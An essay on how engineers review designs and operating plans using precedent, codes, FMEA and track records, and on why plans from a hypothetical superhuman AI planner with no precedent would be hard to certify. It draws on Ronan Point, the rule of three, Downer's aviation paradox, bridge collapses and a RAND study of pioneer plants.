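# Reviewing plans without precedent from superhuman AI planners

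## How design review works and what a superhuman planner would change

In a design review, reviewers examine a design or plan for faults before anyone builds it or carries it out, while corrections are still easy to make. Somebody then decides whether the work may go ahead. Engineers review bridges, aircraft and reactors this way, as well as operating plans such as a refinery's start-up procedure or the pumping schedule of a city's waterworks.

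Reviewers rely heavily on precedent, meaning an earlier plan or design that has been carried out and is similar enough for its record to help them judge a new one. If a proposed footbridge resembles two hundred others, most of what could go wrong with it has probably already gone wrong somewhere and been recorded. An AI system that planned better than any human might propose things unlike anything on record, and it is much less clear what evidence a reviewer could use then.

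### Who reviews a design, and with what

Large projects have formal reviews. NASA divides a project into phases separated by decision points, where a decision authority judges whether the project is ready to go on. The answer may be yes, no, or yes with conditions that the team must meet by an agreed date. American defence programmes work in a similar way. *Technical Reviews and Audits*, from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's procurement staff, says that reviews follow the completion of key events instead of calendar dates, and that a project has to meet entrance criteria for them. Ordinary buildings have a simpler process. An inspector from the local authority compares the drawings with the regulations, and a professional engineer is responsible for the structure.

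Reviewers' tools are mostly written records of past experience. A code is a published standard that sets requirements such as the load a floor must carry or the wind a tower must withstand. A checklist turns the code, and whatever else the organisation has learned, into points for the reviewer to check. A failure catalogue lists ways that systems of a particular kind have failed. *The distribution system*, published by New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, includes a short one for water networks. It reports that faults in American distribution systems led to 57 outbreaks and 9,000 cases of illness between 1981 and 2010. The most common faults were cross-connections, which link drinking water to a dirtier supply, and back-siphonage, in which suction draws dirty water into the mains. The list also includes burst mains, contamination during storage and poor repair work.

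Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is more systematic. The analyst lists a system's components and the ways each could fail, called failure modes, then works out the causes of each failure mode and its effect on the whole system. A common variant also rates severity and probability and combines the ratings into a "criticality". Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, traces the method to a 1949 weapons procedure and a 1955 US Navy procedure, and gives a sample worksheet for a water tank and a valve. NASA used FMEA on Apollo, and food and cosmetics companies use it now.

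The tank has one row. Corrosion could make it leak, which would be catastrophic but very unlikely, and the criticality is high. The valve has two rows. Dirt or corrosion could leave it stuck closed, so that no water gets through. This is as severe as the leak but ranks above it because its probability is "low" rather than "very low". The valve could also stick open and trip the system for no reason. The analyst expects this more often than the other two failures, but it ranks last because it does little harm.

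Much of such a worksheet is drawn from past failures. The analyst writes "stuck closed" because valves have stuck before, and can defend a "low" likelihood only if somebody has counted how often. Teikari (2014) reports in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* that analysts using fault trees, a closely related method, get their failure probabilities from existing databases, documents, reports and industry experience.

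### How one collapse became a rule

Ronan Point was a 22-storey block of flats in London, built from factory-made concrete panels with no frame, so each floor rested on the wall panels directly below. On 16 May 1968, two months after it was finished, a tenant on the 18th floor lit a match for her stove and ignited leaking gas. The explosion pushed out the corner walls of her flat, which were the only support for the walls above. The upper floors fell, and their weight brought down the corner of the building all the way to the ground. *Ronan Point Apartment Tower Collapse and its Effect on Building Codes* (Pearson and Delatte, 2005) reports four dead and 17 injured, one of whom died later.

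UNC Charlotte's teaching case study attributes the collapse to the lack of an alternative path for the load to reach the ground. The official inquiry found that the design met the statutory standards of the day, which did not mention progressive collapse, in which one local failure brings down the next part and then the next. The committee for the precast-concrete code of practice, however, held that the design broke that code. A reviewer who checked the design only against the by-laws could have approved it.

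In 1970 the government wrote the lesson of Ronan Point into the Building Regulations, and Parliament debated how it did so (Hansard, 1970). New buildings of five storeys or more had to meet one of two conditions. Either the structure could lose any one member and still carry its load, with damage confined to 750 square feet of floor and three storeys, or any member whose loss would cause more damage than that had to withstand an extra 5 pounds per square inch. From then on, reviewers of a tower had to ask what would happen if each wall failed, even if they had never heard of Ronan Point.

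The rule was shaped by a single accident. Nicholas Ridley, an MP and civil engineer, complained that civil servants had chosen the 5-pound figure arbitrarily. Reginald Freeson, for the government, answered that it was the only basis available until somebody did the research. The figure was at least in the right range, since investigators estimated that about 3 pounds per square inch had moved the outer wall. The height limit was also a compromise. The inquiry had set it at seven storeys, the advisory committee preferred five, and Ridley asked why it shouldn't be four. The government later dropped the limit and applied the requirement to all buildings, according to HM Government's *Approved Document A* (2013). Another MP, Renée Short, made the objection that matters most for reviewers, which was that a building could comply with the whole amendment and still fall down.

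### Component, interaction and execution failures

In a component failure, such as a sticking valve or a leaking tank, a part stops doing what its specification requires. FMEA suits these failures well because each row of its worksheet starts with a part that has failed.

An interaction failure is a loss caused by how parts affect one another, and it can happen even when every part works as specified. Safety engineers often cite NASA's Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its software registered a landing while the craft was still descending and shut off the engines, and the lander fell to the surface at about 50 miles an hour. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, points out that the hardware and software both performed exactly as their designers intended. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, describes accidents caused by unsafe interactions between components, "none of which may have failed". Thomas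 and Leveson both promote STPA, a newer hazard analysis that competes with FMEA, so they have an interest in pointing out FMEA's gaps. But this gap follows from the layout of the FMEA worksheet, which has no row for a scenario in which no part fails.

An execution failure appears only when people carry out a plan, so a reviewer cannot see it directly in the plan. Thomas gives a simplified account of one from the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Workers ran a pressure test on the well and reported success while oil was already seeping in. They had followed the required procedure, but they did not know that earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading invalid. Someone reviewing the procedure on paper would have seen a sensible test and a sound instrument, because the clog formed on the rig.

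The categories overlap because "interaction" describes the cause of a loss, while "execution" describes when someone could first have foreseen it. The clogged pipe, for example, was also an interaction between one test and the next.

### Confirming a flaw and certifying that there is none

A reviewer needs only one scenario to confirm a flaw. For example, a reviewer who removes a corner wall on the 18th floor of Ronan Point on paper will find that nothing holds up the wall above, so the design fails. To certify that a design has no flaw, the reviewer would have to check that every scenario that could lead to a loss is harmless, and would need some reason to believe the list of scenarios was complete.

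The labour of going through scenarios grows quickly when reviewers consider combinations of failures. Suppose a water network has 200 parts with three failure modes each. An FMEA, which takes failures one at a time, needs 600 rows. There are 179,100 possible pairs of failures in different parts. Neither count includes scenarios in which no part fails.

Putting more work into an analysis does not ensure that it is complete. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Thomas observes that the analyst finds those causes from experience and uses the tree only to record them, so nobody can check that it includes them all. He reproduces a tree for a real aircraft collision-avoidance system that includes a warning that never appears and a controller who takes the warning for a false alarm, but omits a controller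 who does not notice the warning.

Investigators kept finding flaws in Ronan Point for eighteen years after the collapse. Each finding was solid, but none showed that it was the last. The inquiry into the gas explosion found that wind could have had a similar effect. The designers had allowed for winds of 63 miles an hour, but at 200 feet a wind of 105 could be expected about once in sixty years, the building's intended life. Fire was also a danger, as a test confirmed sixteen years after the collapse. In 1986 workers took the block down floor by floor so that investigators could study the joints. "Not a single joint was correct," said the architect Sam Webb, who had pressed for the work, and some joints held less than half the specified mortar.

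In practice, reviewers certify only that the design meets the codes and that a competent search found nothing unacceptable. Trouble-free use of similar designs provides some further assurance, because use tests scenarios that nobody thought to list, and a longer track record provides more of it.

### A planner better than any engineer

A superhuman planner is a hypothetical AI system whose plans achieve their stated goals better than those of the best human experts. The definition covers only stated goals, so such a planner could outperform every engineer on them and still produce a plan that causes a kind of harm its instructions left out.

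A superhuman planner would also disrupt reviewers' reliance on designers to explain departures from usual practice. A human designer has generally studied the same codes and collapses as the reviewer, and can say where a departure begins and what the nearest earlier case is. A planner that searches far more widely might choose a plan with no close precedent, though how often it would do so is an open question.

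Design review also has to settle who is responsible for the plan. In the 1970 debate Austen Albu, the MP who opened it, contrasted two kinds of regulation. A functional requirement states what a building must achieve and leaves the method open, and responsibility falls on the owner, who vests it in a professional engineer. Under fixed design parameters, an inspector has the final say but bears no legal liability if the building fails. For novel construction, Albu suggested a special application procedure in which the owner, through the designer, would take responsibility. Ridley put more trust in reputation, since an engineer whose building collapses has trouble finding further work. These sanctions would fall on the engineer who signed an AI planner's plan rather than directly on the AI, even though the engineer could not have devised the plan.

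### An invented example: the night schedule

Suppose a city's water utility asks an AI planner for a cheaper way to run its network at night. The planner proposes to reverse the flow in two mains, store water in pipes and tanks, and run the pumps when power is cheap. Every pump, valve and pipe would stay within its rated limits, but nobody has run a schedule like it.

Reviewers would find little with the usual tools. The night schedule stays within the equipment ratings, and an FMEA would list pumps that stop and valves that stick, much as it would for the old schedule. Teikari works through a fault tree for a tank that needs water for four hours from two pumps, either of which could supply it alone. Each pump can fail in four ways, so 16 minimal combinations leave the tank short. In a similar tree for the night schedule, every branch would end in a pump that does not deliver. The failure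 catalogue is more useful because it includes contamination during storage. The National Academies add that many measures of water quality change with the time that water spends in the network.

Someone who knows waterworks would also worry about sediment. Rust and other particles settle on the inside of mains, and a disturbance can lift them and discolour the water. Anderson, Sass Braga and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour of particle mobilization and reattachment under flushing conditions in PVC pipes*, tested whether the direction of flow matters. They fed iron oxide particles into a 193-metre loop of plastic pipe, let some of them settle, and flushed the loop at 0.7 metres per second. When they flushed it again at the same speed in the opposite direction, more particles came off, although the force of the water on the pipe wall was no greater. They suspect that joints, bends and dead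 ends shelter particles from flow in one direction, and that some particles came loose in the first flush and stuck again further along.

The effect was small. The first flush released 94 per cent of the total material and the first reversal released 2 per cent, on average well under a gram. The deposits were only hours old, and the water moved much faster than when the particles settled during loading. An old iron main with decades of deposits, under slow night flow, could behave better or worse.

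In 1992 the water utility in Tucson, Arizona, began delivering treated Colorado River water to half of its service area. Megdal and Forrest (2015), in *How a Drought-Resilient Water Delivery System Rose Out of the Desert*, write that this water differed in chemistry from the old groundwater and was "traveling in a different direction through old water mains". Pipes burst, customers lost confidence, and in 1995 voters passed a law that effectively barred the utility from using its new treatment plant. The episode is weak evidence about the effect of flow direction alone, because the city changed the chemistry and the direction together. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation and Arizona* attributes the problems to the water's minerals and pH, old plumbing and the way the city treated the water.

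The reviewer of the night schedule can therefore name one possible flaw and test for it by reversing the two mains on a trial night and sampling the water at the hydrants. If the water runs brown, the test has found the flaw. If it runs clear, the reviewer has ruled out one scenario but still doesn't know what happens after months of reversals, or when reversed mains, stored water and night pumping all act on the network together. Nobody has ever run a similar schedule, so the reviewer can't look to past experience for the answer.

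## What a track record tells a reviewer

If a hundred cities had already run something like the night schedule, its reviewer could learn from their experience what to check, how often such schedules go wrong, and how much spare capacity to keep. That experience would also give some assurance about causes of failure that nobody had thought of. Reviewers have partial substitutes for the first three, but assurance about unknown causes is much harder to get any other way.

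### Questions, rates, margins and unknown causes

Past failures give a reviewer questions to ask. Boeing collects lessons from aircraft in service in a volume, *Design Objectives and Criteria*, which its engineers consult when they plan a new jetliner, according to *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017). Downer, who studies how regulators judge technology, also describes the loss of two de Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954. The corners of their rectangular windows had been causing stress fractures, and airliners now have oval windows. Where no catalogue exists, somebody with the right background can think of some questions, as with the sediment in the reversed mains.

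Past uses also give a failure rate. An army judges a rifle's reliability by counting how often rifles of that type have failed, assuming soldiers will keep using them in much the same way. Downer notes that this assumption did not hold for the US infantry in Vietnam, where humidity and changes in discipline made much of its rifle data unreliable.

Codes turn experience into safety margins. A margin is the load a structure can carry beyond what its designers expect, and the history of structures that stood or fell helps engineers judge how much is enough. Margins also protect against some causes that nobody foresaw. A wall with a margin will resist an unexpected push whether it comes from gas, wind or a lorry. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that particular combinations of events trigger software failures,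 rather than too much of some measurable stress, so the designer has no obvious quantity to increase. The night schedule carries both sorts of risk. Strong pipes will withstand a pressure surge from any source, but their strength does not stop rust inside a main from coming loose.

A long record gives assurance about unknown causes because it includes every loss, whatever its cause. Suppose utilities have run some schedule 3,000 times and two of the runs ended badly. That rate includes failures from causes missing from the failure catalogue as well as those in it, because people can count a failure without understanding it. An FMEA or a fault tree can include only the causes that an analyst thought of.

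Some faults are so rare that only an enormous amount of use will expose them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single installation would almost certainly never encounter such a fault, but ten thousand installations together would encounter it about twice a year.

A utility could run the night schedule thousands of times on a computer model of its network, but this would not replace a track record if the model were wrong. A model that leaves out sediment, for example, will show clear water on every run, whatever would happen in the real pipes. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast, cheap computers have made very long test runs feasible. They add that other doubts then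 matter more, such as whether the program that judges the test results is correct.

### What 300 clean uses would prove

Suppose other cities had run the night schedule 300 times without a loss. The failure rate could still be above zero, because a schedule that fails once in a thousand runs would usually get through 300 of them. By the statisticians' rule of three, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n independent uses without a failure is about 3/n, which is 1 per cent for 300 uses.

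Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain the calculation for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of n clean uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n once n is above 30. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were 1 per cent, 300 clean uses in a row would happen about one time in twenty, and less often at a higher rate.

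| Uses, all without failure | Exact 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | no answer |
| 1 | 95% | not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If each use of a plan fails independently with probability p, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With no uses, this equals 1 for every p, so the track record can't rule out even a plan that always fails. One use without a failure rules out very little more.

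Small records can look more reassuring than they are. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule of three to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The true risk could have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

The upper limit is a worst case, but a reviewer may also want a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5n), or about 0.13 per cent for 300 uses without a failure. This formula is also undefined for zero uses.

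The rule also assumes that the uses are independent. Three hundred consecutive nights in one city are closer to one long use, because the pipes and sediment are the same throughout. One night in each of 300 cities would be much better evidence about the schedule, but it would not show what builds up over a year.

Some statisticians object that the rule of three ignores what people already know. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the example of a contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new one to 167 patients and none reacts, so the upper limit on its risk is 1.8 per cent by the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior, a probability distribution expressing what the analyst believed before seeing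 the data. Its average equals the old agent's risk, and it puts a 95 per cent chance on the true risk being below 0.75 per cent. With this prior, the upper limit after the 167 patients is 0.11 per cent, about a sixteenth of the rule's figure.

This seems a sensible way to reason about a new drug that resembles an old one, but the analyst takes the prior from precedent. A reviewer with no precedent and no uses has nothing to support one prior over another. The priors that statisticians use to express ignorance do not solve this. Winkler and colleagues show that after ten clean uses, such priors can give upper limits anywhere from nearly zero to 24 per cent.

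### Which past cases to count

To estimate a plan's failure rate from experience, a reviewer first has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Any plan belongs to many such sets, and their failure rates can differ widely. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Some invented figures show how the choice of class could change the failure rate estimated for the night schedule. Suppose utilities have changed their pumping schedules to save electricity 2,000 times, and 10 of the changes led to dirty water, a failure rate of 0.5 per cent. Suppose they have also reversed the flow in old mains 50 times, and 10 of the reversals led to dirty water, a failure rate of 20 per cent. The night schedule belongs to both classes. Both rates are correct for their class, but the second is forty times the first.

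A careful reviewer might look for the narrowest class that fits the plan, such as money-saving schedules that both reverse mains and store water overnight. Nobody has run one of those, so the class is empty and the rule of three gives no limit. A wider class has more cases, but they resemble the plan less, and reviewers can't decide how wide the class should be from the numbers alone. For example, they could reasonably disagree about whether to count the Tucson episode, because the utility changed the water's chemistry as well as its direction.

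A reviewer who gives a personal estimate instead of a frequency still has to decide which facts about the plan to base it on. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this difficulty, the reference class problem, affects not only the account that defines probability as a frequency but also its main rivals.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that predicting many cases at once eases the reference class problem, and that purely statistical tools can then keep it small. It accepts that those tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case. Statistics might therefore give some help to a regulator assessing thousands of similar pumping schedules, but would not help a reviewer with one odd schedule.

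The reviewer could also use the AI planner's own history as the reference class. If the planner had already written 500 successful pumping schedules, the reviewer could treat the night schedule as the 501st. Those successes would be real evidence of the planner's competence, but if all 500 schedules kept the water flowing in its usual direction, they would be weak evidence about reversing it.

### The aviation paradox

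Downer's "aviation paradox" is that experts seem to know a failure rate they should have no way of knowing. His argument has six steps.

1. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new jetliner before it carries passengers. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to run for more than a billion hours, on average, before it fails.
2. Tests cannot demonstrate this. One test system would have to run without failure for over 114,000 years, and running many tests in parallel does not bring the time down to anything practical.
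3. Engineers therefore combine tests with calculation. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, two of them side by side have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided that the failures are independent.
4. The tests and the calculations are only approximations of real flight. Engineers fire freshly killed birds into a running engine from a cannon, and experts still dispute the type, number and speed of the birds. Real birds fly in flocks and can hit two engines at once, so the two failures are not independent.
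5. Doubts of this size hardly matter for most products, but they matter a great deal when the claim is one failure in a billion hours. Experts should therefore be unable to know that a new jetliner is so reliable. They should also struggle to build one, because a weakness that they overlook in the assessment is one that they also fail to design out.
6. Jetliners nevertheless turn out to be about as reliable as the FAA's calculations predict. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for much of every day, so analysts can check the predictions against service records.

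Downer resolves the paradox by arguing that the FAA doesn't really rely on the tests and calculations. In his account, it looks at how earlier jetliners have performed, satisfies itself that the changes will do no harm, and assumes that the new model will be about as reliable as the old ones. This works because manufacturers change very little at a time, which he calls design stability. They put fly-by-wire controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

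Predicting a jetliner's reliability takes only a close predecessor and good data on how often it failed. Making jetliners reliable also took decades of investigating accidents, many of them fatal, and correcting designs. In a review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, Downer counts 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate, there would be over 7,000 fatal accidents a year today.

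Concorde is his example of what happens without design stability. It flew more than twice as fast as other airliners and needed new wings, alloys and landing gear. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but it made only about 50,000 flights, while the Boeing 737 made about 232 million. Even if every Concorde flight had landed safely, the rule of three would have shown only that its crash rate was below about one in 17,000 flights.

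The same problem is worse for nuclear reactors. The world had roughly 400 working reactors in 2011. Downer says that even if all of them had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be too few, by a factor of ten, to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. The reactors also differ in type, generation and adaptations to their sites. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that the designs of those plants had little bearing on the safety of others. Downer replies that, by the same reasoning, some reactors' accident-free years aren't evidence about other reactors either. Nuclear regulators therefore have to depend on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to.

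### How small a change has to be

This argument is weakest on design stability, because Downer gives no measure of how much a design can change before its predecessor's record stops applying. He mentions research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers considered the move to composite materials a radical innovation. Downer answers that the engineers' opinion isn't the right test and, if anything, shows how cautious their industry is. This answer isn't very satisfying, because if a change counts as small whenever the aircraft turn out to be safe, no safe aircraft could count against the theory. And if composites were a big change, engineers made it safely with the help of tests and models, which would mean that analysis can do more than Downer allows.

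His better answer is that composites already had a military record. But military aircraft are far less reliable than airliners, and air forces fly them differently, so somebody had to judge how much of that record applied to airliners. More recent statistical work makes such judgements explicit. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use a self-driving car's safe record before a software change to support claims about its safety afterwards. Some of these methods assume that the change is an improvement, and that assumption needs evidence beyond the old record.

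Others give testing most of the credit. Jack Devanney, a blogger who compares nuclear and aviation regulation, notes that aircraft designers work with very thin margins, and he praises the FAA for demanding pass-or-fail tests of full-scale prototypes. Such tests surely catch many faults, but they cannot demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, and pressurisation tests on the Comet missed the cracks at its windows. Downer uses the term "epistemic accident" for a failure that comes from a mistaken belief built into the tests or calculations.

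The argument about reactors also needs narrowing. Downer himself cites estimates of one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 years of reactor operation, so people can learn something from a thin and mixed record. But they can't use it to confirm that the rate for a particular design is hundreds of times lower. Despite the objections, most of Downer's case holds for claims of extreme reliability, where only a very large number of similar uses has been shown to work as evidence. For modest claims, tests and a short record may be enough.

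How much the missing record matters for the night schedule therefore depends on the possible harm. If the worst outcome were a day of brown water and the city could accept a one in ten chance of it, about 30 failure-free trials in different networks would be nearly enough evidence. If the schedule could poison thousands of people, no practical number of trials would be enough. When a system's requirements go beyond the evidence, Littlewood and Strigini see two honest options besides deploying it with limited confidence. The owners can decline to use it, or they can set a less demanding requirement at first and openly treat that as a political decision about acceptable risk.

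## The ways a plan can be new, and how new designs have fared

The night schedule has no track record as a whole, but utilities have experience with each of its parts. How much of that experience a reviewer can use depends on what is new about the plan.

### Five kinds of novelty

A plan can be new in its parts, the way those parts are combined, its scale, its setting or the way it fails, and it is often new in several of these at once.

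| Kind of novelty | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | A component or process that nobody has used in service | A pump that works on an untried principle |
| Combination | Known parts, linked or run together in an untried way | The night schedule |
| Scale | A known design made larger, longer or faster | A tank ten times the size of any earlier one |
| Setting | A known design used in a different place or in different conditions | A network designed for a mild climate, built where the ground freezes |
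| Failure mechanism | The way in which the plan goes wrong | A form of corrosion that nobody has described |

Reviewers can spot new parts, combinations, scales and settings by comparing the plan with earlier ones. They can't spot a new failure mechanism this way, because its novelty depends on what people know about causes of failure, and gaps in that knowledge usually come to light only after something has failed. A reviewer who knew only about pumps might not think of sediment, but could ask a waterworks engineer, who would know about it. Asking colleagues doesn't help if nobody knows of the mechanism.

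By these definitions the night schedule is a new combination. Its pumps, pipes and valves are ordinary, nothing in it is bigger than before, and the city is the same. Its worst known hazard, rust coming loose in the mains, is an old mechanism.

The evidence a reviewer can use depends on what is new about the plan. If one part is new in an otherwise standard plan, the records of the other parts still apply unless the new part affects how they work. If the plan combines familiar parts in a new way, the reviewer has records for each part but not for how they work together. If a familiar plan is used in a new setting, the reviewer has to work out which conditions its record depended on. The US infantry's rifle data proved unreliable in Vietnam because such conditions had changed. Some industries grade equipment by its novelty before approving it, a procedure called technology qualification.

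Scaling up a design can create problems because some effects grow faster than others. If an engineer makes a beam ten times as large in every dimension, it weighs 1,000 times as much, but the cross-section that carries the weight is only 100 times as large, so the beam's own weight causes ten times as much stress. A small version could stand for a century without revealing this problem.

### Opaque plans and new plans

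A plan can also be hard to understand without being new. Suppose the AI planner wrote a schedule as 5,000 timed commands to pumps and valves, with no explanation. A reviewer might take days to work out that the commands fill the tanks at night and drain them during the day, as many utilities do. After that, the reviewer could draw on other utilities' experience to judge the plan. The night schedule, by contrast, can be explained in two sentences, but nobody has run one like it, and a better explanation would not change that.

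A reviewer who confuses opacity with novelty may reject a standard plan because it looks strange, or approve a new one because it is easy to follow. Time, simulation and questions to the planner help with an opaque plan, whereas a new plan needs trials or analysis that does not rely on past results. An AI-made design might look strange for either reason, and nobody can tell whether an opaque plan is also new until someone has understood it.

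### Known parts with new links

Reviewers can easily underrate a new combination because they recognise all its parts. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied how established companies make this mistake. They called an innovation "architectural" if it links the existing components of an established system in a new way while the basic idea behind each component stays the same. In one of their examples, a maker of large ceiling fans faces competition from a small portable fan. Both kinds of fan have blades, a motor and a control, but the portable fan's motor sits in the room beside the blades, so its size, weight and noise matter in new ways.

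Their main evidence came from machines that print circuits on silicon wafers by shining light through a patterned mask. Early machines pressed the mask against the wafer. A later type, the proximity aligner, used much the same parts but left a tiny gap during printing, so the accuracy of the gap became critical. Kasper Instruments, a leading maker of the older machines, treated the change as minor. When customers complained about Kasper's proximity aligner, the company blamed the customers' processing, and its engineers dismissed Canon's successful machine as a copy of their own.

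Henderson and Clark's explanation is that a company organises itself around the product it already makes. Its teams, communication habits and problem-solving methods follow the old links between parts, so it has trouble noticing when the links change. Design reviews may miss such changes too if a pump specialist approves the pumps and a pipe specialist approves the pipes. But Henderson and Clark were explaining why companies lose markets, which is weak evidence about accidents.

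### Bridges that grew until they fell

In 1977 two British engineers, Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker, argued that major bridge collapses follow a pattern. Engineers introduce a new type of bridge cautiously, it succeeds, and they build longer or lighter versions until an effect that was too small to matter in the early bridges becomes large enough to destroy one. Their cases included the Dee bridge (1847), the Tay (1879), Quebec (1907) and Tacoma Narrows (1940), which are roughly thirty years apart.

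The Quebec Bridge is a clear case of novelty of scale. Its designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly recalculating the weight of the steel. During construction, a compressed member buckled under too much load and the bridge collapsed, killing 75 workers. Bridge engineers were already familiar with this kind of failure.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits less neatly. Its span of 2,800 feet was well short of the 4,200-foot span of the Golden Gate Bridge, which had opened three years earlier. Its extreme feature was its slender deck, which was only 39 feet wide and very flexible. A wind of about 40 miles an hour twisted it apart four months after the bridge opened. Wind had already wrecked several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including the one at Wheeling, in what is now West Virginia, in 1854. People had therefore seen the mechanism before, but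 the designers of the 1930s were not guarding against it.

The pattern appeared to continue in 1970, when two steel box girder bridges collapsed during construction. Firth's *Learning from history* describes the collapse of the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, which killed 35 people, and of the Cleddau Bridge in Wales, which killed four. Steel box girders were a relatively new technology that many designers had taken up quickly in the 1960s.

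This is weak evidence about how dangerous it is to extend a design, because Sibly and Walker started with famous failures. The George Washington Bridge, for example, opened in 1931 with a span nearly twice as long as any before it, and it still stands. Measuring the risk would require counting all the bridges that extended an existing design, including obscure ones. The evidence for a thirty-year pattern is even weaker, because it rests on a few dates chosen from a much longer list of collapses.

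Studies of failures are better at showing what goes wrong. The Happy Pontist's *Failed Bridges* (2010), a blogger's review of a book by Joachim Scheer, quotes Scheer's view that more detailed calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures he analysed, because the designers had either never considered some possibility or been grossly rash. That suggests reviewers should spend less time checking calculations and more time looking for what the calculations leave out, though it does not show how many sound bridges had similar omissions.

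### Forty-four process plants

A fairer test needs a sample that includes successes. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a study from the American research institute RAND, used such a sample. The researchers asked companies for plants with some technical novelty, but told them not to choose one solely because its costs or output had been disappointing. Thirty-four companies, mostly in oil, chemicals and minerals, gave confidential data on plants in the United States and Canada. The final sample had 44 plants, with about 400 pieces of information on each.

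They measured each plant's output in the second six months after start-up as a percentage of what its designers intended. The average was 72 per cent, and nearly a quarter of the plants reached half or less. The nine plants in which every process step had already worked commercially averaged 94 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for plants with at least one new step.

Merrow and colleagues then fitted a formula to the 43 plants with enough data:

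output (%) = 85.8 − 9.7N + 0.33B − 4.1W − 17.9S

N is the number of new steps. B is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balance equations that rest on data from earlier plants rather than on theory. These equations track the energy and material going into and out of each step, and engineers use them to choose equipment sizes. W is a score from 0 to 5 for trouble with waste handling during development, and S is 1 if the plant mainly handles solids and 0 otherwise.

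The formula gives about 100 per cent of intended output for a plant that handles liquids, has a waste score of 2 and no new steps, and has 70 per cent of its balances known from experience. The figure falls to about 58 per cent with three new steps and 30 per cent of the balances known, and to about 40 per cent if that plant handles solids instead.

The formula explains about 90 per cent of the variation among these plants. It would probably fit other plants less well, because the researchers chose its four variables from a much longer list after trying them on the same data. Still, an engineer can know every variable before detailed design. A reviewer who counts a plan's new steps can put it in a reference class, the plants with that many new steps, and predict roughly how badly it will do without knowing what will go wrong.

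Combining proven steps in new ways did surprisingly little harm. Merrow and colleagues counted the links between proven steps that nobody had joined before, and expected them to cause at least occasional trouble at start-up. The count correlated only weakly with poor output and added nothing to the formula. This is mildly encouraging for the night schedule, but the sample is small, and a plant can reach full production and still have a dangerous flaw. Some effects of combination may also be hidden in the balance equations. If the first of ten steps is new, engineers have to guess what will flow into the other nine, and the researchers suspected that this was why the equations mattered so much.

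The study is less informative about scale and setting. Plant size was unrelated to output, but this doesn't test a jump in size, because a very large plant may be a copy of one just as large. Plants that were the first in the United States or Canada to use a technology did markedly worse (a correlation of −0.53). But some of them used technology that was new to the world and others used technology brought from abroad, so the result doesn't isolate a change of setting. One possible reason the plants with imported technology had trouble is that strict local environmental rules required new ways of handling waste.

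Novelty also made costs harder to predict. After the researchers removed the effects of inflation, strikes, new regulations and changes of plan, the earliest estimates still averaged only 49 per cent of the plants' final cost, and estimates made late in the engineering averaged 93 per cent. Other things being equal, for each additional tenth of the estimated cost that went into unproven technology, the estimate fell short of the final cost by about three more percentage points.

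The sample is biased because companies chose which plants to offer and the researchers had to drop 14 plants that lacked key data. It also includes only plants that reached production, so it leaves out abandoned projects, which may make new technology look better than it was.

### First flights of rockets

Rocket launches provide a larger record that includes both successes and failures. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that 390 of the 4,378 launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999 failed, or about 9 per cent. A longer version of the paper covers 19 launch systems from that period. About 28 per cent of their first few launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all their launches.

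Analysts have also tended to predict fewer early failures than occurred. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (2018) that a risk assessment usually models a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed many of the early faults and engineers have corrected them, whereas the first crew flies an immature one.

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how far the total early risk of several systems exceeded the part that people understood at the time.

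| System | Early risk as a multiple of the understood risk |
|---|---|
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | about 10 |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |
| Commercial nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |

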